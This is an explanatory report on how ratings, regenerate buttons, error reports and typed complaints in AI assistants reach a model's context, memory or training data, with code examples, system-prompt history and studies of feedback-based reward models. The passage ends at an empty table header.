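# Ratings, Regenerate Buttons and Error Reports in AI Assistants: Do They Change the Conversation or Only Later Training?

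## What are these feedback signals, and what does the model see?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat products that run on large language models, which write text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Most of these products have buttons under each reply that let a user rate it with a thumb up or down, ask for another one, or open a form to report an error. The companies collect the clicks. How a click affects the assistant depends on how the assistant produces its replies.

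Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900, and the assistant answers 29. (It had 28, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.) The user clicks thumbs-down, then asks how many days the first three months of that year had together. The correct total is 90, but carrying over the wrong answer gives 91. Whether the click makes the model more likely to answer 90 depends on what input it receives when it writes the second reply.

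### How a product turns a message into a reply

The model receives the user's message as part of a longer input assembled by the product. An explainer from the University of New Mexico lists the usual contents: a system prompt, stored memory, the conversation so far, documents and the new message. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions from the operator, the company or developer that runs the product. All of this text is the context. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", distinct from the model's training data. Developers measure its maximum size in tokens, pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long.

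Users see only part of what the model reads. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a reply in which Claude said its context contained more instructions after the system prompt that Anthropic publishes, covering memory, past chats, web search and files. A model's account of its own input can be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the text of the prompt would be. But it is consistent with Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which lists memory, search results and files among the things the model reads besides the user's latest message.

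The model uses its weights to turn the context into a reply. These are numbers that are set in training and don't change during ordinary use. They hold whatever the model can recite without help, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls parametric memory. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, on how the company served Claude 3. Tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same file, and "the model file never changes and is immutable once loaded". Under that arrangement, adjusting the weights for one annoyed user would mean giving that user a separate file.

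The model itself keeps nothing between replies, a property engineers call statelessness. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that the interface is stateless by default, so developers must send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it. This storage does not give the model a memory of its own, and OpenAI still counts and bills all the earlier text in a chain of replies as input each time. Even with a stored conversation, according to OpenAI's *Text generation*, text that a developer passes as instructions applies only to the current request unless the developer sends it again.

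According to the Anthropic guide, the assistant's earlier turns need not come from Claude, since a developer can write them by hand and send them as part of the history. When Claude writes its next reply, the only conversation it sees is the transcript the product supplies.

These guides describe interfaces for developers, and outsiders cannot inspect the software behind the companies' own chat apps. But Willison describes the same process for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model's input is the current conversation plus the new prompt, and a new chat starts without any earlier messages.

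In the February example, the second request contains the question, the answer 29 and the follow-up. It doesn't include the thumbs-down unless the product adds text about it, which doesn't happen automatically. If the user had typed that 1900 was not a leap year, that sentence would have been in the context for the next reply and later ones, for as long as it fitted. In a very long chat it may not fit. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can run the context window on a "first in, first out" basis, which removes the oldest text first.

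### The signals

Explicit feedback is a signal that a user deliberately gives to judge a reply. Thumbs are the standard form, though some products use stars or emoji reactions. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents the feedback options that ChatGPT offered in May 2023. Clicking either thumb opened a comment box with a few checkboxes. When a user requested a new reply, ChatGPT also asked whether it was better than the original, worse or the same. A year later, ready-made categories of complaint had replaced the box that followed a thumbs-down, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two replies side by side and asked the user to pick one.

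A side-by-side choice ranks two replies but, unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, doesn't show whether either is any good. A user can correctly pick the better reply even when both are false. In a post titled *Stupid Feature* on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of having to choose between two wrong answers and, on another occasion, between two that were practically the same.

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76.0% had given a thumbs rating, 62.9% had rated a regenerated reply and 29.0% had written a comment. The respondents came from the researchers' own networks, online forums and a paid survey platform, so these percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general. The order is still plausible because thumbs ratings, the most common signal, are also the quickest to give, though they provide the least explanation.

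Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer tool AI Studio, lists what the company records with each rating: the prompts and replies, uploaded files, any comment, and the model and settings used. For a side-by-side vote, Google also stores all the options shown. A thumbs-down alone gives almost no information about what was wrong, but someone who later reads the conversation with it can often work that out.

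Implicit feedback is a signal that the company infers from behavior. Some of it comes from buttons that users press for their own purposes. Regenerate asks for another reply to the same message. In Gemini, it works only on the latest reply, and arrows let the user flip between versions (Google, *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*). Edit changes a message the user has already sent, and Stop cuts a reply off halfway. Other implicit signals, such as copying the answer, accepting a suggested line of code or leaving, need no special button. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point to further signals in the workplace: whether a customer accepted the proposed solution, whether an employee had to edit the draft before sending it, and whether the result passed a compliance check. These signals require no effort from the user, but many are ambiguous, since a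 person who leaves after one reply may have found what they came for or given up.

Users also give feedback by simply typing it. Using a scheme from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) separates praise from four kinds of negative message:

- the user rephrases the request;
- the user points out that the reply was wrong;
- the user points out the error and gives instructions for correcting it;
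- the user asks for information that the reply left out.

The paper calls all of these implicit feedback. But a message telling the assistant it was wrong is a deliberate judgment, so it fits better with explicit feedback, while a bare rephrasing leaves others to infer the judgment. The label hardly matters for the next reply, because typed feedback is already part of the conversation and needs no special channel to enter the context.

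### Three things that go by the name "error flag"

When a user reports that a reply is wrong, the report goes to the company. In Gemini, the user clicks "Bad response" and can add a reason, such as that the reply was offensive or unsafe. There are separate forms for general problems and legal complaints. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, specially trained reviewers look at the submitted material, and Google uses it to develop its products and machine-learning technology.

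An operator's flag comes from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, here usually "violates a policy" or "does not". The user may have reported nothing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor a conversation as it happens. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, which changes the context and so the next reply. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether.

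A block can also change which model answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the Claude apps by default rerun it on one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models, tell the user, and leave Opus selected for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back, but Anthropic warns that the block may recur if the original request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the earlier message. Editing can help because the old text otherwise goes into the context again every time. Developers get a more explicit notice. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, the policy area concerned. Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that harmless work in cybersecurity or biology can trigger the classifiers.

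A machine error message reports a technical failure rather than anyone's opinion of the reply. Many assistants can call tools, such as a weather service or a program that runs software tests, and these calls sometimes fail. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the developer's program then sends Claude the text of the error with a marker that the call failed. If the weather service is down, Claude says so in its reply. If the call lacked a required detail, such as the location, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologizing. A failed software test can work the same way, by adding text to the context that states what went wrong. This kind of flag acts the most directly of the three because its purpose is to inform the model's next step.

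### How human judgments get into the weights

To change the weights, a company has to train the model further. The best-known method that uses people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Cooper and Zafiroglu describe it as starting with a model that writes two replies to one prompt and a human rater who picks the better one. The company uses many such decisions to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge a reply. It then adjusts the assistant's weights so that the assistant's replies score higher with the reward model. The company typically recruits the raters before release, but clicks from a live product can feed the same process. OpenAI, for example, trained reward models on ChatGPT users' feedback about non-factual replies, together with other labelled comparisons. This reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up compared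 with GPT-3.5.

### Three routes from a signal to a reply

A signal can therefore reach the assistant's behavior through the current conversation, through something the product stores about the user, or through training.

| Route | What changes | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-conversation | The context of later replies in the same conversation | The user in that conversation | Until the text drops out of the context or the conversation ends |
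| Per-user | Memory, settings or a profile that the product draws on in later conversations | One user, or a group that shares a memory | Until someone edits or deletes the entry |
| Training | The weights | Everyone who uses the new version | Until a later version replaces it |

The per-user route works through the context and leaves the model's weights unchanged, although it looks like learning from the outside. In Willison's description of ChatGPT's memory feature as it stood in 2024, the assistant records a short note, such as the user's name or a preference, and the product adds the note to the context of later chats.

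Tablan and colleagues tested stored notes on simulated customer-service conversations for a bank. An agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools) attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After each attempt, it learned only whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for itself into an external store that it could search on later attempts. With Mistral Large as the model, the success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without the store, and 2.6 times when the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The agent was repeating the same tasks, the verdicts were always right, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Feedback from users' clicks would be much less reliable. But the experiment shows that one bit of feedback can change later behavior without changing the model's weights, if the system has a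 way to save what the agent learned and retrieve it later. Every agent connected to the store could also use it, so a "per-user" memory can in practice be shared across a whole organization.

A single feedback signal may reach the model in several ways. A typed correction enters the context immediately, may be saved as a memory note, and may appear in training data months later. A thumbs-down on a Claude response may at least reach the training data, since Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company may train its models on such feedback and the surrounding conversation.

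Some changes don't fit neatly into one category in the table. When a flag switches the conversation to another model, the next reply comes from different weights even though no training has taken place. A company can also change the assistant for all its users by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the weights. Anthropic lists this, along with updating reward models, as a possible response when its checks find harmful replies. If a fault disappears the day after a user reports it, the cause may therefore be a new system prompt rather than retraining, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

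## Does a rating or an error report change the next reply?

In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a thumbs-down or an error report probably doesn't change the next reply. The click creates a record for the company, while the model still writes its reply from the conversation. Outsiders can check much of this directly in chat interfaces with public code, but the evidence for these three products is indirect because the companies don't publish the software that assembles the model's context.

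### The path of a click

OpenAI's *Handle feedback* describes how ratings work in ChatKit, a tool developers use to add a chat window to their own products. The developer turns on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with one setting. When a user clicks one, the chat window sends the rating to the developer's server, along with the identifiers of the conversation and the rated items. A function the developer writes then stores the rating "anywhere you like". OpenAI suggests using ratings to flag broken answers, retrain on good ones or alert humans, all of which happen outside the conversation.

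Unlike the rating, the user's next message goes to the model, as part of the list of messages described in *Chat*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its developer interfaces. A developer could add the rating to that list with little code, for example as a line stating that the user disliked the last answer. Some products do use votes to personalize what a user gets.

Amazon's assistant for companies, Q Business, also handles ratings through a separate call from the chat, according to Amazon's documentation. A successful call returns an empty response, so the chat window receives nothing it could pass on to the model. This doesn't rule out an effect on later replies, because Amazon's servers could still look up the stored rating.

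### Interfaces with public code

Open WebUI is a chat interface that organizations can run on their own servers with models of their choice. Open WebUI's *Evaluation* describes two uses for a rating and mentions no effect on the next reply. A rating can count towards a ranking of models that only administrators see, provided that another model has answered the same message. It also saves a snapshot of the conversation. The developers are still building a feature that would use these snapshots for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

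The code fits this description. In a public copy of the source code of Open WebUI, ratings go into their own database table. Each record can hold:

- the rating and the model that wrote the reply;
- any other models that answered the same message;
- a reason and a written comment from the user;
- the identifiers of the chat and the message;
- the snapshot of the conversation.

The functions in that file add, find, edit and delete these records, and count how often users voted for or against each model. One function fetches all the ratings for a given chat, so another part of the program could use it to add them to the context, but this file alone doesn't show whether any part does. Someone who runs Open WebUI could check by recording the request the program sends to the model after a click and comparing it with the request it sends without one. If the two are identical and go to the same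 model, the click cannot have influenced the reply.

Suppose the user who got the wrong length for February 1900 clicks thumbs-down and writes in the comment box that 1900 was not a leap year. The correction goes into the feedback table, so the model doesn't read it before its next reply, as it would if the user had typed it in the chat.

HuggingChat, the chat product of the AI company Hugging Face, instead saves the score as part of the message. The code change that introduced the buttons, *add thumb up/down voting system for messages*, has the browser send each vote to a separate address. A later change by the developer julien-c, in *Export to parquet*, suggests that the score does not automatically go wherever the message text goes. The tool that administrators used to export conversations had copied only the sender and text of each message, and julien-c had to edit it to include the score.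 The code that builds the model's input also copies only the fields that developers name.

Ratings can still change later replies indirectly. If an Open WebUI administrator sees one model losing most comparisons, they may replace it, and everyone on that server will then get replies from a different model. That change comes from the administrator's decision, which has no connection to the conversation in which the user gave the rating.

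### What Anthropic tells Claude about the button

Anthropic publishes the main part of the system prompt for the Claude apps, so outsiders can read what Claude is instructed to say about the thumbs-down button. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the version for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If a user seemed unhappy or was rude, Claude was instructed to respond normally and then explain that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation", but that the user could press the button to give feedback to Anthropic.

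This statement is easy to misread, because a typed correction does work for the rest of the chat. A user who took it literally might have stopped correcting Claude in the chat and clicked the button instead, which would not have changed the next reply.

By autumn 2025, Anthropic no longer included the statement about retaining or learning. In the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it instructed Claude to respond normally and inform the user about the button. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, dates the original Haiku 4.5 prompt to October 15, 2025. In the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 16, 2026, Anthropic made the mention optional, so that Claude "can" let an unhappy user know about the button (*System Prompts*, 2026).

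A shorter version appears in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated June 9, the Russian edition of a page whose prompt is in English. In this version, Claude can respond normally to an unhappy user and also mention the button "for feedback to Anthropic". The same sentence appears in the September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and the November 9 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). All three prompts also let Claude suggest the button when it declines to write malicious code.

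The prompts don't give a reason for the deletion, and the deletion is not evidence that Claude has started to learn from clicks. The old sentence would be wrong for some users today, because the 2026 prompts list settings that let Claude search past chats and generate memory from them. For users who have turned these on, the product does retain information from earlier chats.

An instruction about what to say is poor evidence of what the software does. The same prompts offer better evidence in their list of reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send to Claude during a conversation, "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The six names refer to images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property, long conversations and a general "system warning". None refers to ratings, though "system warning" is too vague to show what triggers it. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder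 to the end of the user's message, so it can already give Claude new text partway through a chat and could report a thumbs-down the same way.

The unpublished instructions that seem to follow the published prompt could still include a notice about ratings. Willison found signs of these instructions when Fable 5.1 described rules for ending a conversation that aren't in its published prompt. But nothing in the published text suggests that they include a notice about ratings.

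### ChatGPT and Gemini

In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Outsiders therefore have no official text showing how OpenAI and Google instruct ChatGPT and Gemini to describe the buttons, or which notices the companies add to the context.

OpenAI's ChatKit guide explains how other companies can collect ratings, but OpenAI may have built ChatGPT differently. Google describes a human review of error reports, which happens too late to affect a reply that Gemini writes seconds after the click. This review doesn't show whether Google's software also passes the rating to the model.

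The case that the buttons have no effect on the next reply in these two products therefore rests mostly on how chat software generally works. A company would have to deliberately add the button presses to the model's context. It would also have some reason not to, since a thumbs-down alone doesn't identify what to fix and might lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

### A test that outsiders could run

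A tester without access to the code could look for an effect by comparing many replies that follow a rating or error report with many that don't. One reply of each kind wouldn't be enough, because chat models normally generate text partly at random, so identical input can produce different replies.

The two groups need identical text up to the click. The tester could ask the assistant to choose between two titles for a talk and reply with the title alone, then keep only the conversations in which it picked the first title. The tester clicks thumbs-down in a random half of these, then asks in all of them which title to use in the end and counts how often the assistant switches to the second. If the rating reached the model, the assistant would presumably switch more often after a thumbs-down. Trial runs can help find a pair of titles for which the assistant switches about half the time without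 a click.

Suppose there are 200 conversations in each group. For an outcome that occurs half the time, the standard error of the difference between the groups (its typical size from chance alone) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 percentage points. If the assistant switched in 104 conversations with a click and 100 without, the difference would be 2 points. The data would then be compatible with anything from an 8-point decrease to a 12-point increase, which would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

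A test of this size could miss even a moderate effect. If clicking raised the switching rate by 10 percentage points, the result would be statistically significant only about half the time. With about 390 conversations per group, the chance of a significant result would rise to roughly 80%. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations, so narrowing it to 2 percentage points would take about 4,800 per group.

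Some details of the setup could spoil the result:

- The tester should start a new chat each time and turn memory off. Otherwise a click in one conversation might affect the conversations without clicks.
- Conversations with and without clicks should alternate in random order over the same hours, because the company might change the model or the system prompt halfway through.
- Whoever scores the replies shouldn't know which group they came from.
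- A third group should get a typed complaint, such as "I don't like that title", in place of the click. If even this doesn't change how often the assistant switches, the question is too insensitive to detect an effect of the button.

There is also a small cost to others, since the company would receive 200 thumbs-downs that don't reflect anyone's opinion.

The companies' prompts and developer guides contain no result of this kind. So far, the case that clicks don't change the next reply rests on documentation and code, not on measurements of the finished products.

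### Why the assistant's own answer is weak evidence

A user could also click thumbs-down and ask the assistant whether it saw the rating, but the answer may not be reliable, because a model produces statements about itself the same way it produces any other text, from its weights and its context. Willison asked Claude Opus 4 which model it was through the developer interface, where the apps' system prompt doesn't apply, and the reply identified it only as Claude, made by Anthropic. The apps' system prompt includes the exact model name, so a more specific answer there would come from the prompt, not from insight into the model's own workings.

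When Claude told an unhappy user in mid-2025 that it couldn't learn from the conversation, it was following an instruction, and would have given the same answer whatever the software did with a rating. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarize changes to Claude's prompts, mainly because he is concerned that Claude's own system prompt might influence its summary.

A user who asks "Did you see my thumbs-down?" is also telling the assistant about the rating. If the assistant then apologizes and offers a better answer, it may be reacting to the question alone.

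The tester can avoid this by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down at random and asking the assistant each time to guess which it was, without giving a hint. An assistant with no information about the clicks will be right about half the time, and in 200 rounds its score should usually fall between 43% and 57%. A score well above that range would be good evidence that ratings reach the model, but a score within it would be less conclusive, since the operator might have instructed the model not to reveal the ratings.

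## What does the regenerate button do?

The regenerate button makes the model answer the same message again. The product normally leaves the rejected reply out of the context, so the model receives neither the old answer nor any notice that the user disliked it. The new reply differs mainly because the software picks words partly at random.

### Same input, new draw

Suppose a HuggingChat user has just read that February 1900 had 29 days and clicks the button. In Hugging Face's *Conversation trees*, a public code change that reworked the retry feature, the server takes these steps:

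1. It creates an empty reply beside the old one, under the same question.
2. It gathers the messages from the start of the conversation up to and including the old reply.
3. It removes the old reply from that list. The developer's comment in the code explains that the prompt doesn't need it.
4. It sends the remaining messages to the model and writes the result into the empty reply.

The model gets the question about February exactly as it did the first time. For each next token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If the wrong answer, "29", has a probability of 70% and the right answer, "28", has 30%, about three in ten regenerated answers will be right. In a longer reply, one different word near the beginning can lead to a very different text, because every later word depends on the ones before it.

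Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of Amazon's guidance for interface designers, describes the same process and compares it to reshuffling a deck of cards.

Regenerating doesn't always send the model the same input. If web search is on, HuggingChat's code runs the search again and may find different pages. Bugs can also change the input. In *Kagi Assistant sees earlier reply after you edit your message*, a user of the search company's assistant complained that regenerating sent the old reply to the model along with the question. In the user's example, the model answered a first greeting by claiming they had met before.

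### Branches

The old reply usually stays in storage. Trigger.dev's *Branching conversations*, a guide for developers who build chat products, recommends saving each message with a pointer to its "parent", the message it follows. Two replies to one question have the same parent, so the conversation becomes a tree. The software assembles the model's context by following the pointers from the last message of the selected branch back to the first message, so the model never receives the other branches.

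Trigger.dev lists ChatGPT, Open WebUI and LibreChat, another open-source chat interface, among the products that store messages this way. A public copy of Open WebUI's code matches this description. Each message has one parent and a list of children, and the conversation has a marker for the current message. For ChatGPT, the evidence comes from users. In *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user inspected the data that ChatGPT's server sent to the browser and found edited versions and parent-child links. This supports the claim about storage but doesn't show which messages ChatGPT sends to the model.

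Choosing a branch affects every later reply on it. If the user regenerates until the assistant answers 28 and then asks how many days the first three months had, the context contains the right number, and the model is more likely to answer 90. A thumbs-down would have left the 29 in the context. Similarly, someone who regenerates an email until it sounds informal will probably get informal revisions. Scholarly's *Retrying with a Different Model*, a help page for a smaller product, tells users that the version they have selected is the context for their next message.

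Products differ in how they treat later messages when a user regenerates a reply from the middle of a conversation. Under Cloudscape's guidance, the system removes them all. A system that stores the conversation as a tree can keep them on the old branch.

According to *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, ChatGPT replaced the arrows that let users move between replies with a version history in 2026, and continuing from another version now required a new chat. OpenAI had already introduced a "Branch in new chat" option in September 2025, which Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) describes as copying the history up to a chosen message. Continuing from an earlier reply therefore takes more work than before, so users may settle for the latest one.

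### Buttons that change the request

Some retry menus give the model new information. AI Design Patterns' *Response Refinement*, a page in a gallery of AI interfaces, shows five options in ChatGPT: try again, add details, more concise, search the web and think longer. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes the first three in the college's own chat service and says that the interface passes the user's choice back to the model. If a user picks "more concise" and the second reply is shorter, that is because the model received the request.

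It is less clear what a plain "Try again" sends in these menus. Dartmouth's description covers all three options together, so its interface might add a short instruction even to "Try again". Outsiders can't see what text, if any, ChatGPT adds.

Other products let users switch models. GitHub (2025) introduced a retry button for its programming assistant Copilot that sends the same prompt and conversation to a model of the user's choice. A different model has different weights, so it may reliably solve a problem that the first one keeps failing.

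Unlike clicking the button, typing "try again" adds a message after the old reply, so the model can read what it wrote and avoid repeating it. It may also stick too closely to its first attempt. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ZhurinovBeket asked how to get earlier replies back, and the answer was to type "regenerate" as a new message, which would keep the old reply visible. This also keeps the old reply in the context, which the answer left out.

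| Action | Does the model get the old reply? | What changes in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regenerate | Normally not | Usually nothing |
| "More concise" or "Add details" | Depends on the product | An instruction about the reply |
| Retry with another model | Normally not | The model |
| Edit the original message | Normally not | The user's wording |
| Type "try again" | Yes | A new message after the old reply |

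### Why it can feel as if the assistant took the hint

Suppose 30% of the replies a model would give to some request would satisfy the user. Each try then fails with probability 0.7, and the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 1 − 0.2401 ≈ 76%.

The model learns nothing from failed attempts, so after three failures, the fourth still has a 30% chance of being satisfactory. But the user stops at the first good reply, so a successful series always consists of bad replies followed by a good one. An assistant that improved in response to criticism would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, a tester could send the same message in fresh chats and check whether regenerated replies are satisfactory more often than first replies.

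The calculation assumes that each try at this particular request has a 30% chance of success, which may be wrong if 30% is an average over many requests. If the model succeeds 60% of the time on half of requests and never on the other half, the average is still 30%, but four tries will produce a good reply for only about 49% of requests. After three failures, the request is probably one the model never answers well, and the chance that a fourth try works is below 4%. At that point it makes more sense to rewrite the message than to click again.

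A satisfying reply may also be wrong. Someone who doesn't know the leap-year rule for century years might accept 29 days in February straight away, or regenerate a correct answer of 28 because it looks odd. Regenerating many times also makes rare replies more likely to appear. A reply with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries.

### What a regeneration tells the developer

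The model receives no signal that the user clicked, but the company can record the click. It is harder to know why the user clicked. Omnifact, whose chat product has a regenerate button, suggests using it when the answer is unsatisfactory, when the user wants an alternative, or when the reply has too much or too little detail. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* also advises users to stop and regenerate a reply that hangs, so some clicks reflect a technical fault.

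A user who regenerates a reply may still value the first one. In *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, a subscriber says that people often retry because an answer is partly useful, then combine the best sections of several attempts. Logging the first answer as rejected would leave out the fact that the user found part of it useful.

A regeneration is still valuable to developers because it produces two replies to the same input, which training on comparisons requires. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025), the usual method is to pair the replies that a reward model scores highest and lowest. With a regenerate button, the user can judge the replies instead. If someone rejects one reply and continues from another, a developer can record the one they continued from as preferred.

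How well such a pair shows the user's preference depends on the interface. A user who goes back to the first reply after reading the second has fairly clearly chosen the first. Continuing from the second is weaker evidence, especially where going back takes extra steps, and the user may just have got tired of clicking. If the user asked for a shorter version, the two replies also answer different requests, and the pair may mainly show that this user wanted fewer words.

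### Chai's experiment with retries

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, tested regenerate clicks as a training signal on a large scale. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these conversations more engaging without paying people to label replies.

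Their chatbot was a version of GPT-J (6 billion weights) fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They did not change its weights during the experiment, but trained a separate reward model on users' behavior. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. This is like pressing regenerate three times in advance and having another model choose among the four replies. If 30% of candidates were good and the reward model always recognized them, users would get a good reply 76% of the time.

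The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. The researchers labeled a reply as bad if the user had regenerated it and as good otherwise. They labeled each reply separately rather than pairing rejected replies with their replacements. The labels must have contained many errors, since users may regenerate a good reply out of curiosity or put up with a poor one. For comparison, the researchers also trained reward models to predict whether the conversation would continue.

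In tests on live users, a reward model trained on 1.5 million replies with retry labels lengthened the average conversation by 8.6% compared with no reward model. With 12 million replies, the gain was 20.6%. A model trained on the same number of replies to predict whether the conversation would continue achieved a gain of 50.9%, which is unsurprising because its training target was closer to conversation length.

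The researchers then followed separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table gives the changes relative to a group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

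The model trained on retries barely lengthened conversations, but it raised day-30 retention about twice as much as the model trained on continuation did. Retry clicks are noisy, but they apparently held some information about whether users would return that wasn't in conversation length. The combined model did best, although its lead over the model trained on retries alone could be due to chance, since each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Oddly, the model trained on retries didn't reduce retries any more than the other two models did.

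Star ratings helped less. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. In a separate test, reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by at most 9.8%.

Increasing the number of candidate replies from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by another 13.6%, but it also quadrupled the computation needed to generate them. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

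All these outcomes measure engagement, which Chai had a commercial interest in raising. Irvine and colleagues didn't test whether the replies were more accurate or better for users. Their preprint also has an "X" in place of some numbers. The results come from conversations with characters designed to entertain, and someone asking an assistant about leap years may regenerate a reply for different reasons.

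## Which kinds of feedback do change the replies a user gets?

Feedback changes a later reply if the product puts it, or something derived from it, into the model's context. A typed complaint enters the context automatically, but a thumbs-down normally doesn't. Products can also pass on other signals, such as scores, operators' notices, tool errors, memory notes and tone settings. Any of these can change the next reply, though not necessarily for the better.

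### Typed complaints in real conversations

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines typed complaints in two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, so it contains many short test questions. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for their chat logs. WildChat's conversations are longer and closer to everyday use.

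The researchers first read 109 conversations and labeled every user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or neither. Users' second messages contained feedback in 43 of 74 cases in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat did. Praise was rare. These shares are high partly because the researchers also counted rephrased requests and questions about missing information as feedback.

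GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labeled more conversations using a prompt that included examples. On the hand-labeled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Some of the "complaints" in the later experiments were therefore probably ordinary messages.

From each collection, the researchers took 1,000 excerpts, each with a request, a reply, an apparent complaint and the reply to that complaint. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, then answered each request twice, first given only the request and then given the old reply and the complaint as well. A reward model compared the answers in pairs, once with the complaint in its input and once with only the request. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair won.

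| Comparison | LMSYS, judged with the complaint | LMSYS, judged on the request alone | WildChat, judged with the complaint | WildChat, judged on the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer from the request alone vs. original reply | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| New answer using the complaint vs. original reply | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| New answer using the complaint vs. new answer from the request alone | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
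| Original model's second reply vs. its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| New answer using the complaint vs. original model's second reply | 81% | 81% | 70% | 71% |

Reading the complaint seemed to help on LMSYS, where it raised the win rate over the original reply from 81% to 89%, but on WildChat it lowered the win rate from 89% to 84%. When the two new answers were compared directly, the one written with the complaint won 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the LMSYS result is compatible with a tie, but the WildChat result is not.

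The complaints clearly changed the answers. When the reward model judged answers against the request alone, those written with the complaint did much worse, presumably because they addressed something the request hadn't mentioned. If a user asks for a plot and then complains that the y-axis has no label, a reply with just the missing line of code would be useful to that user but incomplete as an answer to the original request.

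The complaints may have failed to improve the answers overall for several reasons. Some weren't complaints at all, and others may have been too vague to use. Seeing the old reply may also have kept GPT-4o-mini close to a bad first attempt. The reward model that scored the answers never received the old reply, so if a user wrote "make it shorter", it couldn't check whether the new answer was shorter.

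The researchers didn't test rewriting the original request to include the complaint, which users can do in a chat product by editing their message. This gives the model the missing information without the failed reply, so it could work better than either method in the experiment.

Weaker models often failed to improve their replies after a complaint. In LMSYS, where an open model called Vicuna-13B wrote most of the replies, the second reply scored higher than the first only 58% of the time, even when the reward model took the complaint into account. For the 2023 GPT models in WildChat, the figure was 74%. GPT-4o-mini's replies to the same complaints beat the original models' second replies in 81% of cases in LMSYS and 70% in WildChat. Today's assistants are much stronger than any of these models, so they may respond better to complaints.

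### Training on the same complaints

The researchers also tested whether complaints could improve a model permanently. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on GPT-4o-mini's new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to the 80 fairly short two-part questions in MT-Bench and to 500 of the longer, harder questions in WildBench, which come from real chats.

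The table shows the scores for training on WildChat conversations. Higher is better, and the two scales aren't comparable.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
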